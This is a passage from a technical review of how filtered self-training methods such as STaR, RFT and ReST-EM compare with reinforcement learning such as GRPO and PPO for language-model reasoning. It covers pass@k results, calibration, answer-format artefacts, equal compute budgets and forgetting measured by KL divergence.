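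The number of samples needed depends on coverage, measured as the average of 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving that most likely answer. If the probability is 0.01 on every prompt, the coverage coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method that learns by sampling from the base model provably needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N samples comes close to the best possible efficiency. RL can do better if it has a bonus for exploring unusual answers and the model has a suitable structure, but standard GRPO has no such bonus.

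### The gap between generating and verifying

The most likely answer may be wrong, so sharpening only helps if correct answers tend to score higher. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. In their example, a model gives five answers to a word problem, and three are correct. A verifier accepts three of the five, and two of those are correct. Filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and filtering produces no accuracy gain for the model to learn through fine-tuning.

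Song and colleagues had models check their own answers. Qwen-2-72B answered 81.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own yes-or-no judgements added 2.5 points. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point for every Qwen-2 model, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but filtering didn't help the smaller Qwen-2 models on four-by-four grids. It raised the 72B model's accuracy on them from 8.8% to 25.8%.

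STaR and ReST-EM filter answers much better than self-checking does, because their verifier has the answer key. On GSM8K, a perfect filter could add up to 18 points to Qwen-2-72B's score, instead of 2.5. The verifier therefore supplies information the model lacks, though only one bit per answer, so the claim that self-training adds nothing new fits self-checking better than it fits these methods.

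Self-checking also soon stops helping much. When Song and colleagues applied it repeatedly on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. Part of the early improvement came from fine-tuning teaching the required answer format rather than from sharpening, which is why accuracy for two of the models rose by more than the gap after the first round.

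### Training without a filter

If training mainly reinforces what a model already prefers, it might work without filtering out wrong answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning*. At each step, the model wrote one answer per problem, and they immediately fine-tuned it on that answer, right or wrong. They compared this with GRPO, which used eight answers per problem and a verifier. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

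| Attempts (k) | Base model | Online SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 36.0 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 41.5 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| 64 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
| 256 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| 1,024 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 |

The method depends on sampling and training at different temperatures. If a model trains on its own unfiltered answers at the temperature at which it sampled them, the average update is zero, and Li and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in that case. They therefore sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and trained at 1. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at the lower temperature picks the first about 66% of the time, and fine-tuning moves the model towards that figure. Over many steps, the model becomes more and more certain of the tokens it already favoured.

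A large part of GRPO's gain at k = 1 may therefore come from greater certainty, which does not require a verifier. Part of the gain also comes from testing all three models at a temperature of 1, where this base model does badly. Lowering the temperature would have closed some of the gap without any training. Both trained models still beat the best pass@1 that the base model reaches at any temperature.

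The filter can still be useful despite this result. GRPO led at four or more attempts, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the verifier from the effects of GRPO's extra samples and its use of wrong answers. Unfiltered training also relies on the model mostly preferring right answers. When the model prefers a wrong answer, Online SFT reinforces the mistake, while a filter would remove it. Running the same online procedure with and without a filter would be a fairer test.

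The last row also conflicts with Yue and colleagues' results, since both trained models were still ahead of the base model at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which suits base models better, so the number of attempts a base model needs to catch up depends partly on the sampling temperature.

### Less variety and poorer calibration

A more certain model gives less varied answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 16 answers by Qwen3-4B-Base to a competition problem had 15.6 different openings on average. After GRPO, the average fell to 3.2, and nearly every answer began "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Loss of variety does not explain all of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL model until its output was as random as the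 base model's, the RL model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts at each problem.

The quality of the filter seems to matter in self-training. Song and colleagues found that over three rounds of self-checking, Qwen-1.5-7B's pass@k on GSM8K rose at low k but fell at high k. The same happened when a 72B model did the checking. When they filtered with the true answers instead, pass@k did not fall at high k, up to k = 128. They explain that an imperfect verifier sometimes approves a wrong answer, and the model then settles on it. ReST-EM, which also used true answers, raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tried. Self-training filtered with an answer key therefore need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, at least over a few rounds.

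The other possible drawback is overconfidence. STaR trains the model only on correct answers, so the training includes no examples of its own reasoning being wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, asked models whether each of their answers was correct and took the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as the model's confidence. They then grouped answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. The table shows results on MATH before and after three rounds of STaR.

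| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 0.196 | 0.179 |

Yeom and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that self-training makes models overconfident. Calibration became much worse in one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B. Even that model became better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 0.364 to 0.099. STaR hardly changed the accuracy of the Llama models, so their results are weak evidence of how successful self-training affects confidence.

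### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that lucky guesses can raise pass@k when k is large. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read through the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one valid solution to five of six. They also point to programming, where a guess almost never passes every test and the base models still caught up.

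In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated the check so that they could apply it at scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if the final number was right and another model judged the reasoning correct and complete. By this measure, a 32B Qwen model trained with RL beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. This is direct evidence against the view, although it depends on the judge model, whose reliability Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand.

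They also prove that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.46, and the others about −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common. Filtering has the same effect, as in the two-step example from Chang and colleagues. But the GRPO proof is compatible with sharpening, because it concerns reasoning the model already produces some of the time.

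Another objection is that most RL runs are too short and too narrow to produce anything new. Liu and colleagues make this argument in *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues shows that longer training on a single kind of problem can make the loss worse, so variety in the training problems may matter as much as the length of the run.

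### Evidence from 2026

Two experiments from late 2026 support the view that RL mostly draws on abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising because it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average. The paper also found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, their RL-trained Qwen3-4B solved 19.8% and its base model 10.3%, but with 256 attempts both solved about 61%. An 8B model showed the same pattern.

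Zhang and colleagues also found that RL does more than strengthen the base model's own preferences. They sampled from the base model with the probability of each complete answer raised to the fourth power, the kind of sharpening Huang and colleagues describe. On MATH-500, this recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain across three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain, although the sampler also failed more often there, and 22% of its responses contained no final answer.

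They then let the base model write each answer, substituting the RL model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on AIME. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions, after the same opening word, recovered only about half of the gain. RL had therefore changed which token was most likely at a few important positions. The change may still count as sharpening in the wider sense, since a verifier can raise the probability of a correct answer that the base model rarely gives.

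At 256 attempts, this combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. Combining the models therefore keeps most of the gain in reliability while losing less variety. The combination scored 5.9 points above the base model, but the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero, so the result does not show that RL found solutions that the base model could not.

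## Do the methods differ when given the same data?

The most direct way to test the four views is to give filtered self-training and reinforcement learning (RL) the same base model, problems, verifier and number of rollouts. If the two are nearly the same algorithm, they should perform about equally well. If fine-tuning memorises, RL should do better on new problems. Three comparisons come close to this test, but their results differ. In 2024, iterated RFT did about as well as PPO. In October 2026, GRPO beat RFT by 8 to 11 points. In November 2026, SFT matched GRPO, but only when it used answers that came mostly from a model already trained with RL.

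### Expert iteration and PPO in 2024

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO on two Llama 2 models. Their expert iteration was iterated RFT, where each round sampled 96 answers per training question and restarted from the original model. They continued until accuracy stopped rising, which took two to five rounds. The table shows greedy accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems.

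| Test and starting point | Model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after SFT on human solutions | 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, after SFT on human solutions | 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

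Expert iteration was well ahead on SVAMP and slightly ahead on GSM8K when the model had first learned from human solutions. But starting from that fine-tuned model, it needed roughly ten times as many rollouts as PPO, which reached its best accuracy after about 60,000. Havrilla and colleagues also tried expert iteration on GSM8K without human solutions, using only four answers per question. It then needed about as many rollouts as PPO but finished a few points lower than with 96 answers per question. With equal rollouts, PPO would probably have had a small lead on GSM8K.

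Havrilla and colleagues think the methods performed alike because neither explored much beyond what the model could already do. After SFT on human solutions, most models of the same size scored within three percentage points of each other when given 96 attempts per question. A 7B model given only half the usual SFT solved 76% of the questions this way, compared with 77% after PPO and 80% after expert iteration. They also point out that each token a model picks has a predictable result, since it is just added to the text. Imitating successful attempts is known to work well in such settings, while PPO has more of an advantage when chance plays a large part in what happens after each choice.

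### GRPO and RFT on 100 problems

Chaudhry used far fewer problems and a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. One of the harder problems is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median. Six numbers remain after the two filters, and the answer is 652.

Chaudhry graded each problem by sampling eight answers from the base model. A problem was easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. There were three training sets: 100 easy problems, a mixed set of 100 problems split about evenly between the three grades, and a curated set of 73. The curated set contained the problems from the mixed set that the base model had solved at least once but not every time, because only these would give GRPO something to learn from at the start.

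Chaudhry ran each method three times on each training set. For RFT, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each training set and kept the best. GRPO used one published recipe with no search, so better tuning cannot explain a lead for GRPO. The table's first column gives greedy accuracy on 300 held-out problems, the second gives average accuracy on the same problems for answers sampled at temperature 1, and the third gives pass@64 on 100 of them. All figures are percentages.

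| Training | Greedy | Sampled | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Three rounds of RFT, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |
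| GRPO, format reward | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |

GRPO's greedy accuracy was 8.4 points higher than RFT's on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. Chaudhry had planned only the curated comparison before training, and GRPO had more rollouts than RFT in that comparison. But the gap was nearly as large on the other two sets, where both methods had 19,200 rollouts, so the extra rollouts do not explain it.

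Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of them, and the RFT models averaged between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO reached 58.0% after training on the mixed set and 40.7% after training on easy problems alone. The base model scored 92% on easy test problems, so neither method had much room to improve there.

The pass@64 column fits the view that both methods mainly make a model more reliable. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of the problems, and no trained model did better. The small drops after training are within the uncertainty of a 100-problem test. GRPO did, however, make a single attempt far more likely to succeed.

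The last two rows are controls that use GRPO with rewards unrelated to correctness. In one, a coin toss decided the reward for each answer, and greedy accuracy dropped by almost 20 points. In the other, every answer that finished within the length limit and clearly stated a result earned the reward, whether right or wrong, and greedy accuracy fell slightly. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy therefore depended on rewarding correct answers.

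The format reward raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, higher than any version of RFT. RFT's improvement in sampled accuracy may therefore come from learning to finish with a clear answer rather than from better reasoning. The transfer gains may have the same cause. On 500 GSM8K problems, the base model scored 88.0%, RFT about 91% to 92%, and GRPO about 93%, but the model with the format reward scored 93.2%. Each control was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

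Long answers make the results harder to interpret. Chaudhry counted any answer that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong, and GRPO's models, which wrote longer answers, reached this limit more often. Even if every unfinished RFT answer on the held-out problems had been right and every unfinished GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

The results on the out-of-distribution problems, which have longer chains and wider ranges, are inconclusive. GRPO scored 30.8% to 33.8% and RFT 25.5% to 28.5%, but between 20% and 55% of the answers in each GRPO run reached the length limit. When Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the models trained on the curated set, GRPO's lead on these problems grew from 3.0 to 11.5 points. This suggests that the original limit had lowered GRPO's measured lead, although 11% to 31% of its answers were still too long.

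### Why RFT gained so little

No single-round RFT run clearly improved greedy accuracy over the base model, so the gap between the methods is about as large as GRPO's entire gain. Yuan and colleagues, among others, found that RFT added several points, so Chaudhry may have tested an unusually weak version.

One likely weakness of RFT is that it kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated its training set. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers, or about 7%. GRPO counteracts this by giving rare correct answers more weight. A limit of ten answers per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, could have raised the hard problems' share to as much as 30%. The tuning runs could not fix the imbalance, because they varied only the learning rate and the number of passes.

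RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would let it close most of its gap with GRPO. The test was not ideal, because 20 of the 27 problems that curation removed were hard. GRPO did about equally well on both sets, probably because it already ignores problems whose answers all receive the same score. On the mixed set, such problems made up 26% to 29% of its groups in the first 25 steps and 61% to 70% in the last 25.

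RFT also sampled only from the base model. The three rounds added 3.2 points on held-out problems, which is about 30% of the 10.9-point gap between GRPO and RFT on the curated set. This share is uncertain because the three-round version also made more updates and trained on more answers, and because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points may come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 rounds of sampling, its higher learning rate or its extra rollouts.

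### SFT with as many rollouts as RL

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues asked whether SFT transfers poorly to other subjects simply because it gets less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. GRPO sampled eight answers per problem. They built SFT datasets that matched different parts of what GRPO had used.

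| What matches GRPO | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems | About 10,000 | One correct answer to each problem that GRPO solved during training |
| Correct rollouts | 39,623 | As many correct answers to each problem as GRPO produced |
| All rollouts | 138,264 | The 39,623 correct answers plus 98,641 wrong ones |

None of these answers came from the base model. One version of each dataset came from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with GRPO, and another came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. The experiment therefore does not test filtered self-training. The largest dataset also included wrong answers, and SFT made them more likely in the same way as the right ones.

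SFT on answers from the RL-trained copy nearly matched GRPO when given enough data. With one correct answer for nearly every problem, SFT averaged 38.7% on the 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 33.8% for the base model. SFT scored just below GRPO when its dataset had as many answers as GRPO had correct rollouts, and 43.7% when it had as many as GRPO had rollouts in total. Replacing a tenth of that dataset with answers from Qwen3-14B gave 44.4%, but using only Qwen3-14B's answers gave 36.7%.

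Hou and colleagues describe the 44.4% score as better than RL's, but the margin is about the size of the uncertainty from the tests alone, and they trained each model only once, so it is safer to call the result a tie. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B-Base, where GRPO scored 42.5% and the best mixture 42.6%.

Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers involved nearly as much training as one pass over the largest dataset, but produced a lower average score outside mathematics. The number of different answers therefore seems to matter independently of the amount of training.

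Wrong answers may have helped because much of their reasoning was sound. When Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check 10,000 wrong answers from each source, it rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% of them, and another model did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones did not improve the score, which was 43.4% instead of 43.7%.

The results show that fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of texts can give it most of what another copy of the model learned through RL, including gains outside mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that SFT itself prevents generalisation. The results do not show that the base model could have produced equally useful answers without RL.

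### Answer formats in the averages

Some of the individual scores behind these averages are implausibly low. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10%. The scoring program must therefore have been unable to read most of the model's answers.

Hou and colleagues found that the base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro and 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 45.0% and 70.4% for the same model when the prompt contains a few worked examples, which also show the model how to present its answers. After GRPO, the model scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, almost the same as the base model with examples. Most of GRPO's apparent gain on this benchmark could therefore be a change in how the model presents its answers.

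Hou and colleagues used a popular testing program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the program finds a model's final answer by searching for simple patterns, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) reports that scores on multiple-choice tests vary with how the tester extracts the answer. A model that chooses the right option but states it in an unexpected form can score zero.

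To show how much this affects the comparison, the table leaves out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, where the scores are least plausible. It lists scores in per cent for the models trained on at most one answer per problem.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | Average of all 12 benchmarks | Average without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
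| SFT, RL-trained copy's answers | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the ten remaining benchmarks, GRPO's lead over SFT on the RL-trained copy's answers was 1.6 points, down from about five, and its lead over the best mixture almost disappeared. SFT nearly matched GRPO there with one answer per problem, before Hou and colleagues added more data.

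The effect of more data is also in doubt. Going from one correct answer per problem to the largest dataset raised the average by five points, but raising only the two MMLU-Pro scores to GRPO's level would have raised it by 3.7. Hou and colleagues report the largest datasets' results as averages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from these two tests. An effect on formatting would also explain why wrong answers were as useful as right ones, since the model can learn from both how to finish an answer.

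Other comparisons have similar problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on RL for language models and found that most had understated the base model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model does when tested properly. Their LessWrong version of the analysis lists changes that can, without training, produce gains like those reported: using the right answer format, extracting answers better, sampling at the recommended temperatures, and including worked examples in the prompt.

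In another direct comparison, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task and tested it on that task and several others. RL alone did best, SFT followed by RL came next, and SFT alone did worst. According to the researchers, SFT did poorly because the model had learned one way of answering and could no longer produce the formats that the other tests required. This inflexibility is a real fault, but it differs from memorising problems or failing to learn a skill.

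### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues instead think more answers help because larger datasets contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each training answer, such as parity arguments or the pigeonhole principle, and sorted the labels into 138 methods. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The RL-trained copy's data covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

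They then built a dataset that excluded answers using rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on it used rare methods 455 times and was right 40 times. A model trained on the unrestricted data used them 550 times and was right 108 times. This is some evidence that models reuse rare methods from mathematics in other subjects. However, 40 right out of 455 is slightly worse than guessing, so unreadable answers may have distorted this test too. Hou and colleagues also compare the models' use of rare methods, not their overall accuracy.

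They support the explanation with a proof about a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. In the proof, each question has K correct answers, and each answer depends on a different clue. Training questions can contain all the clues, but each test question contains only one. RL learns every answer equally well and passes the test. SFT learns from data in which one answer is common and the others are rare. It passes on answers that make up at least 1/log K of the data, but succeeds at most half the time on answers that make up 1/K or less. For 100 answers, these thresholds are roughly 22% and 1%.

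The proof matches the experiment only loosely. It depends on each solution method's share of the data, and sampling more answers from the same model doesn't change that share on average. No more than four methods can each have a 22% share, so the theorem cannot explain how SFT would benefit from covering more than a hundred. The proof also assumes that RL can increase the exact probability of all correct answers at once, but in practice RL learns only from the answers it samples, which may never include the rare ones.

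### What counts as an equal budget

"The same data" can mean the same problems, the same number of sampled answers (rollouts), the same number of training examples or the same computing time. Matching one of these usually leaves the others unequal. The table shows this for the two training sets on which Chaudhry gave both methods equal numbers of rollouts. The GPU-hours are totals for three training runs, and the other figures are averages per run.

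| Training set and method | Rollouts sampled | Rollouts used | Tokens in training (millions) | Updates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, RFT | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2 | 6,920 | 21.3 |
| Easy, GRPO | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4 | 300 | 15.5 |
| Mixed, RFT | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9 | 1,992 | 7.0 |
| Mixed, GRPO | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0 | 300 | 27.1 |

On the easy set, RFT trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO and still finished 8.4 points behind, so a lack of training does not explain its lower score. On the mixed set, GRPO took nearly four times as many GPU-hours. This comparison understates RFT's computing time, because it excludes the sampling, which all the RFT runs shared, and the search for good settings. Still, a developer limited by computing time might have been able to use more than 19,200 samples for RFT.

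Hou and colleagues matched the number of training examples but not the compute used to produce them. They obtained the SFT data by running GRPO and then sampling again from the resulting model, with up to 128 attempts per problem for the smaller datasets. SFT therefore took more compute in total than the RL run it matched. This is reasonable for studying what SFT can learn from good data, but a developer using this method would still have to run RL.

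The methods that Havrilla and colleagues compared each took about a day, despite the tenfold difference in rollouts. PPO needed more memory, which slowed its sampling. Expert iteration was at least as good as PPO for the time it took, but PPO used rollouts more efficiently.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Self-training comes closest to RL when it has many problems and draws new samples during training. Chaudhry's RFT had at most 100 problems and one batch of samples from the base model, and it fell far behind RL. Havrilla and colleagues used thousands of problems and sampled again in each round, and their methods nearly tied on GSM8K. Xiong and colleagues also used many problems and new samples, and they report that RAFT and GRPO nearly tied. This suggests that having few problems, old samples or both hurts RFT's performance, but the comparisons also differ in their models, algorithms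 and tests.

Hou and colleagues' result fits this pattern only partly. Their SFT used fixed samples from a model that RL had already improved. These samples didn't come from the model being trained, but they were better than any RFT could have drawn from the base model at the start.

Ren and colleagues attribute other disagreements among studies comparing SFT with RL to brief training, solutions of uneven quality, weak base models and tests of old abilities instead of new ones. These explanations apply mainly to SFT on answers the model didn't write itself. They matter less for Chaudhry's result, because RFT made several passes over its answers and the test covered the skill that both methods trained.

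### An experiment that would decide

Training the same base model in four ways could separate the main causes of any difference between the methods. The four runs would cover every combination of two choices: whether the answers come from the base model once or from the current model at every step, and whether training uses wrong answers as well as correct ones.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
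|---|---|---|
| **Sampled once from the base model** | RFT | GRPO's update on stored answers |
| **Sampled anew at every step** | RFT with constant resampling | GRPO |

All four would need the same number of rollouts, the same weight on each problem and equally thorough tuning. Without equal weights, GRPO could win just because it puts more emphasis on hard problems. Each run should also draw its own samples. Chaudhry's RFT runs all shared one set of samples, so the variation between them understates how much the results depend on chance.

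A fifth kind of run would apply SFT to the correct answers a model generated during GRPO training, in their original order. This would be a cleaner version of Hou and colleagues' experiment, because the answers would come from a model still in training, not a finished one.

Researchers would train with each method on 100 problems and again on 10,000, then test on held-out problems, longer problems and other subjects. They would set the length limit high enough that almost no answer reaches it. To separate better reasoning from better presentation, they would also need a run with a format reward, and scores for the base model with worked examples in its prompt.

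If RFT with constant resampling matched GRPO at both sizes, Chaudhry's gap would come mainly from old samples, as we would expect if self-training is a form of RL. If GRPO's update on stored answers did nearly as well as full GRPO, wrong answers would matter more than fresh samples. If RFT caught up with GRPO only when trained on 10,000 problems, that would support the view that self-training generalises when it has enough problems. The best support for the view that fine-tuning memorises would be if the fifth kind of run did well on held-out problems but failed on longer ones and other subjects, even though it learned from GRPO's own answers.

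The small version would not need much compute. One of Chaudhry's GRPO runs on the mixed set took about nine hours on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU. If the other runs took as long, five of each kind would need roughly 225 GPU-hours.

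## Does it matter that samples come from the current model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it has just written, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps training on answers the base model wrote at the start. Fresh samples could make the model better at the new task and keep it from losing abilities it already had. The evidence for the second benefit is much stronger.

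*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) gives a reason to expect the first benefit. A model that learns from another writer's solutions practises in situations it seldom reaches on its own. If it later makes an early mistake that the other writer never made, its training hasn't prepared it for what follows, and the errors compound. This argument applies most strongly to SFT on outside answers, because RFT's samples start out as the model's own and only go out of date as training changes the model.

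### KL divergence

Studies of forgetting often measure how far training has moved a model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers to a prompt, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)) over all answers y

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives each with probability 0.5. If training shifts these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from the base model to the trained one is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If training shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.61. The base model and both trained models always answer correctly, so how far a model has moved cannot be judged from its accuracy on a new task.

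The divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Putting the trained model first gives 0.37 and 0.64, and the divergence can never exceed 0.69 in this example. With the base model first, it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving one of the base model's answers approaches zero.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they ran SFT and RL with many different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method offered. For the language models, they used GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They tested these models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

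As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on the old tasks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most steeply after training on mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, so this part of the work compares RL with distillation.

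To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many labellings were equally correct, just as a word problem can have many correct solutions. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on those. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence from the base model on the new task, the results for RL and for SFT on two arbitrary labellings all fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

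In this test case, SFT could even forget less than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the base model's own preferences. This suggests that forgetting depends on the final model rather than the algorithm used to train it.

On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a test closer to filtered self-training, comparing GRPO with a method that amounts to RFT with constant resampling. The two methods balanced learning and forgetting similarly. A method that also penalised wrong answers, but took all its answers from other models, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so penalising wrong answers does not seem to be what protects old abilities. However, the experiment left out ordinary RFT. Its off-policy methods also used answers that were both fixed and written by another model, so it can't separate the effect of using old answers from the effect of using another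 model's answers.

The omission is more interesting because, if the paper's theory carried over directly to practice, RFT should forget very little. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one with the smallest KL divergence to a given model is that model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is what RFT samples from. The theorem puts the trained distribution first in the divergence, whereas the measure that best predicted forgetting puts the base model first, but the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit test.

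### Fixed and fresh answers from the same model

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Retaining by Doing* and found that the model forgot a great deal. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic game. They tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with MATH and two sets of safety prompts. For self-training, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the initial model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. For distillation, they used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. A negative number is a gain.

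| Model | New task | Distillation | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

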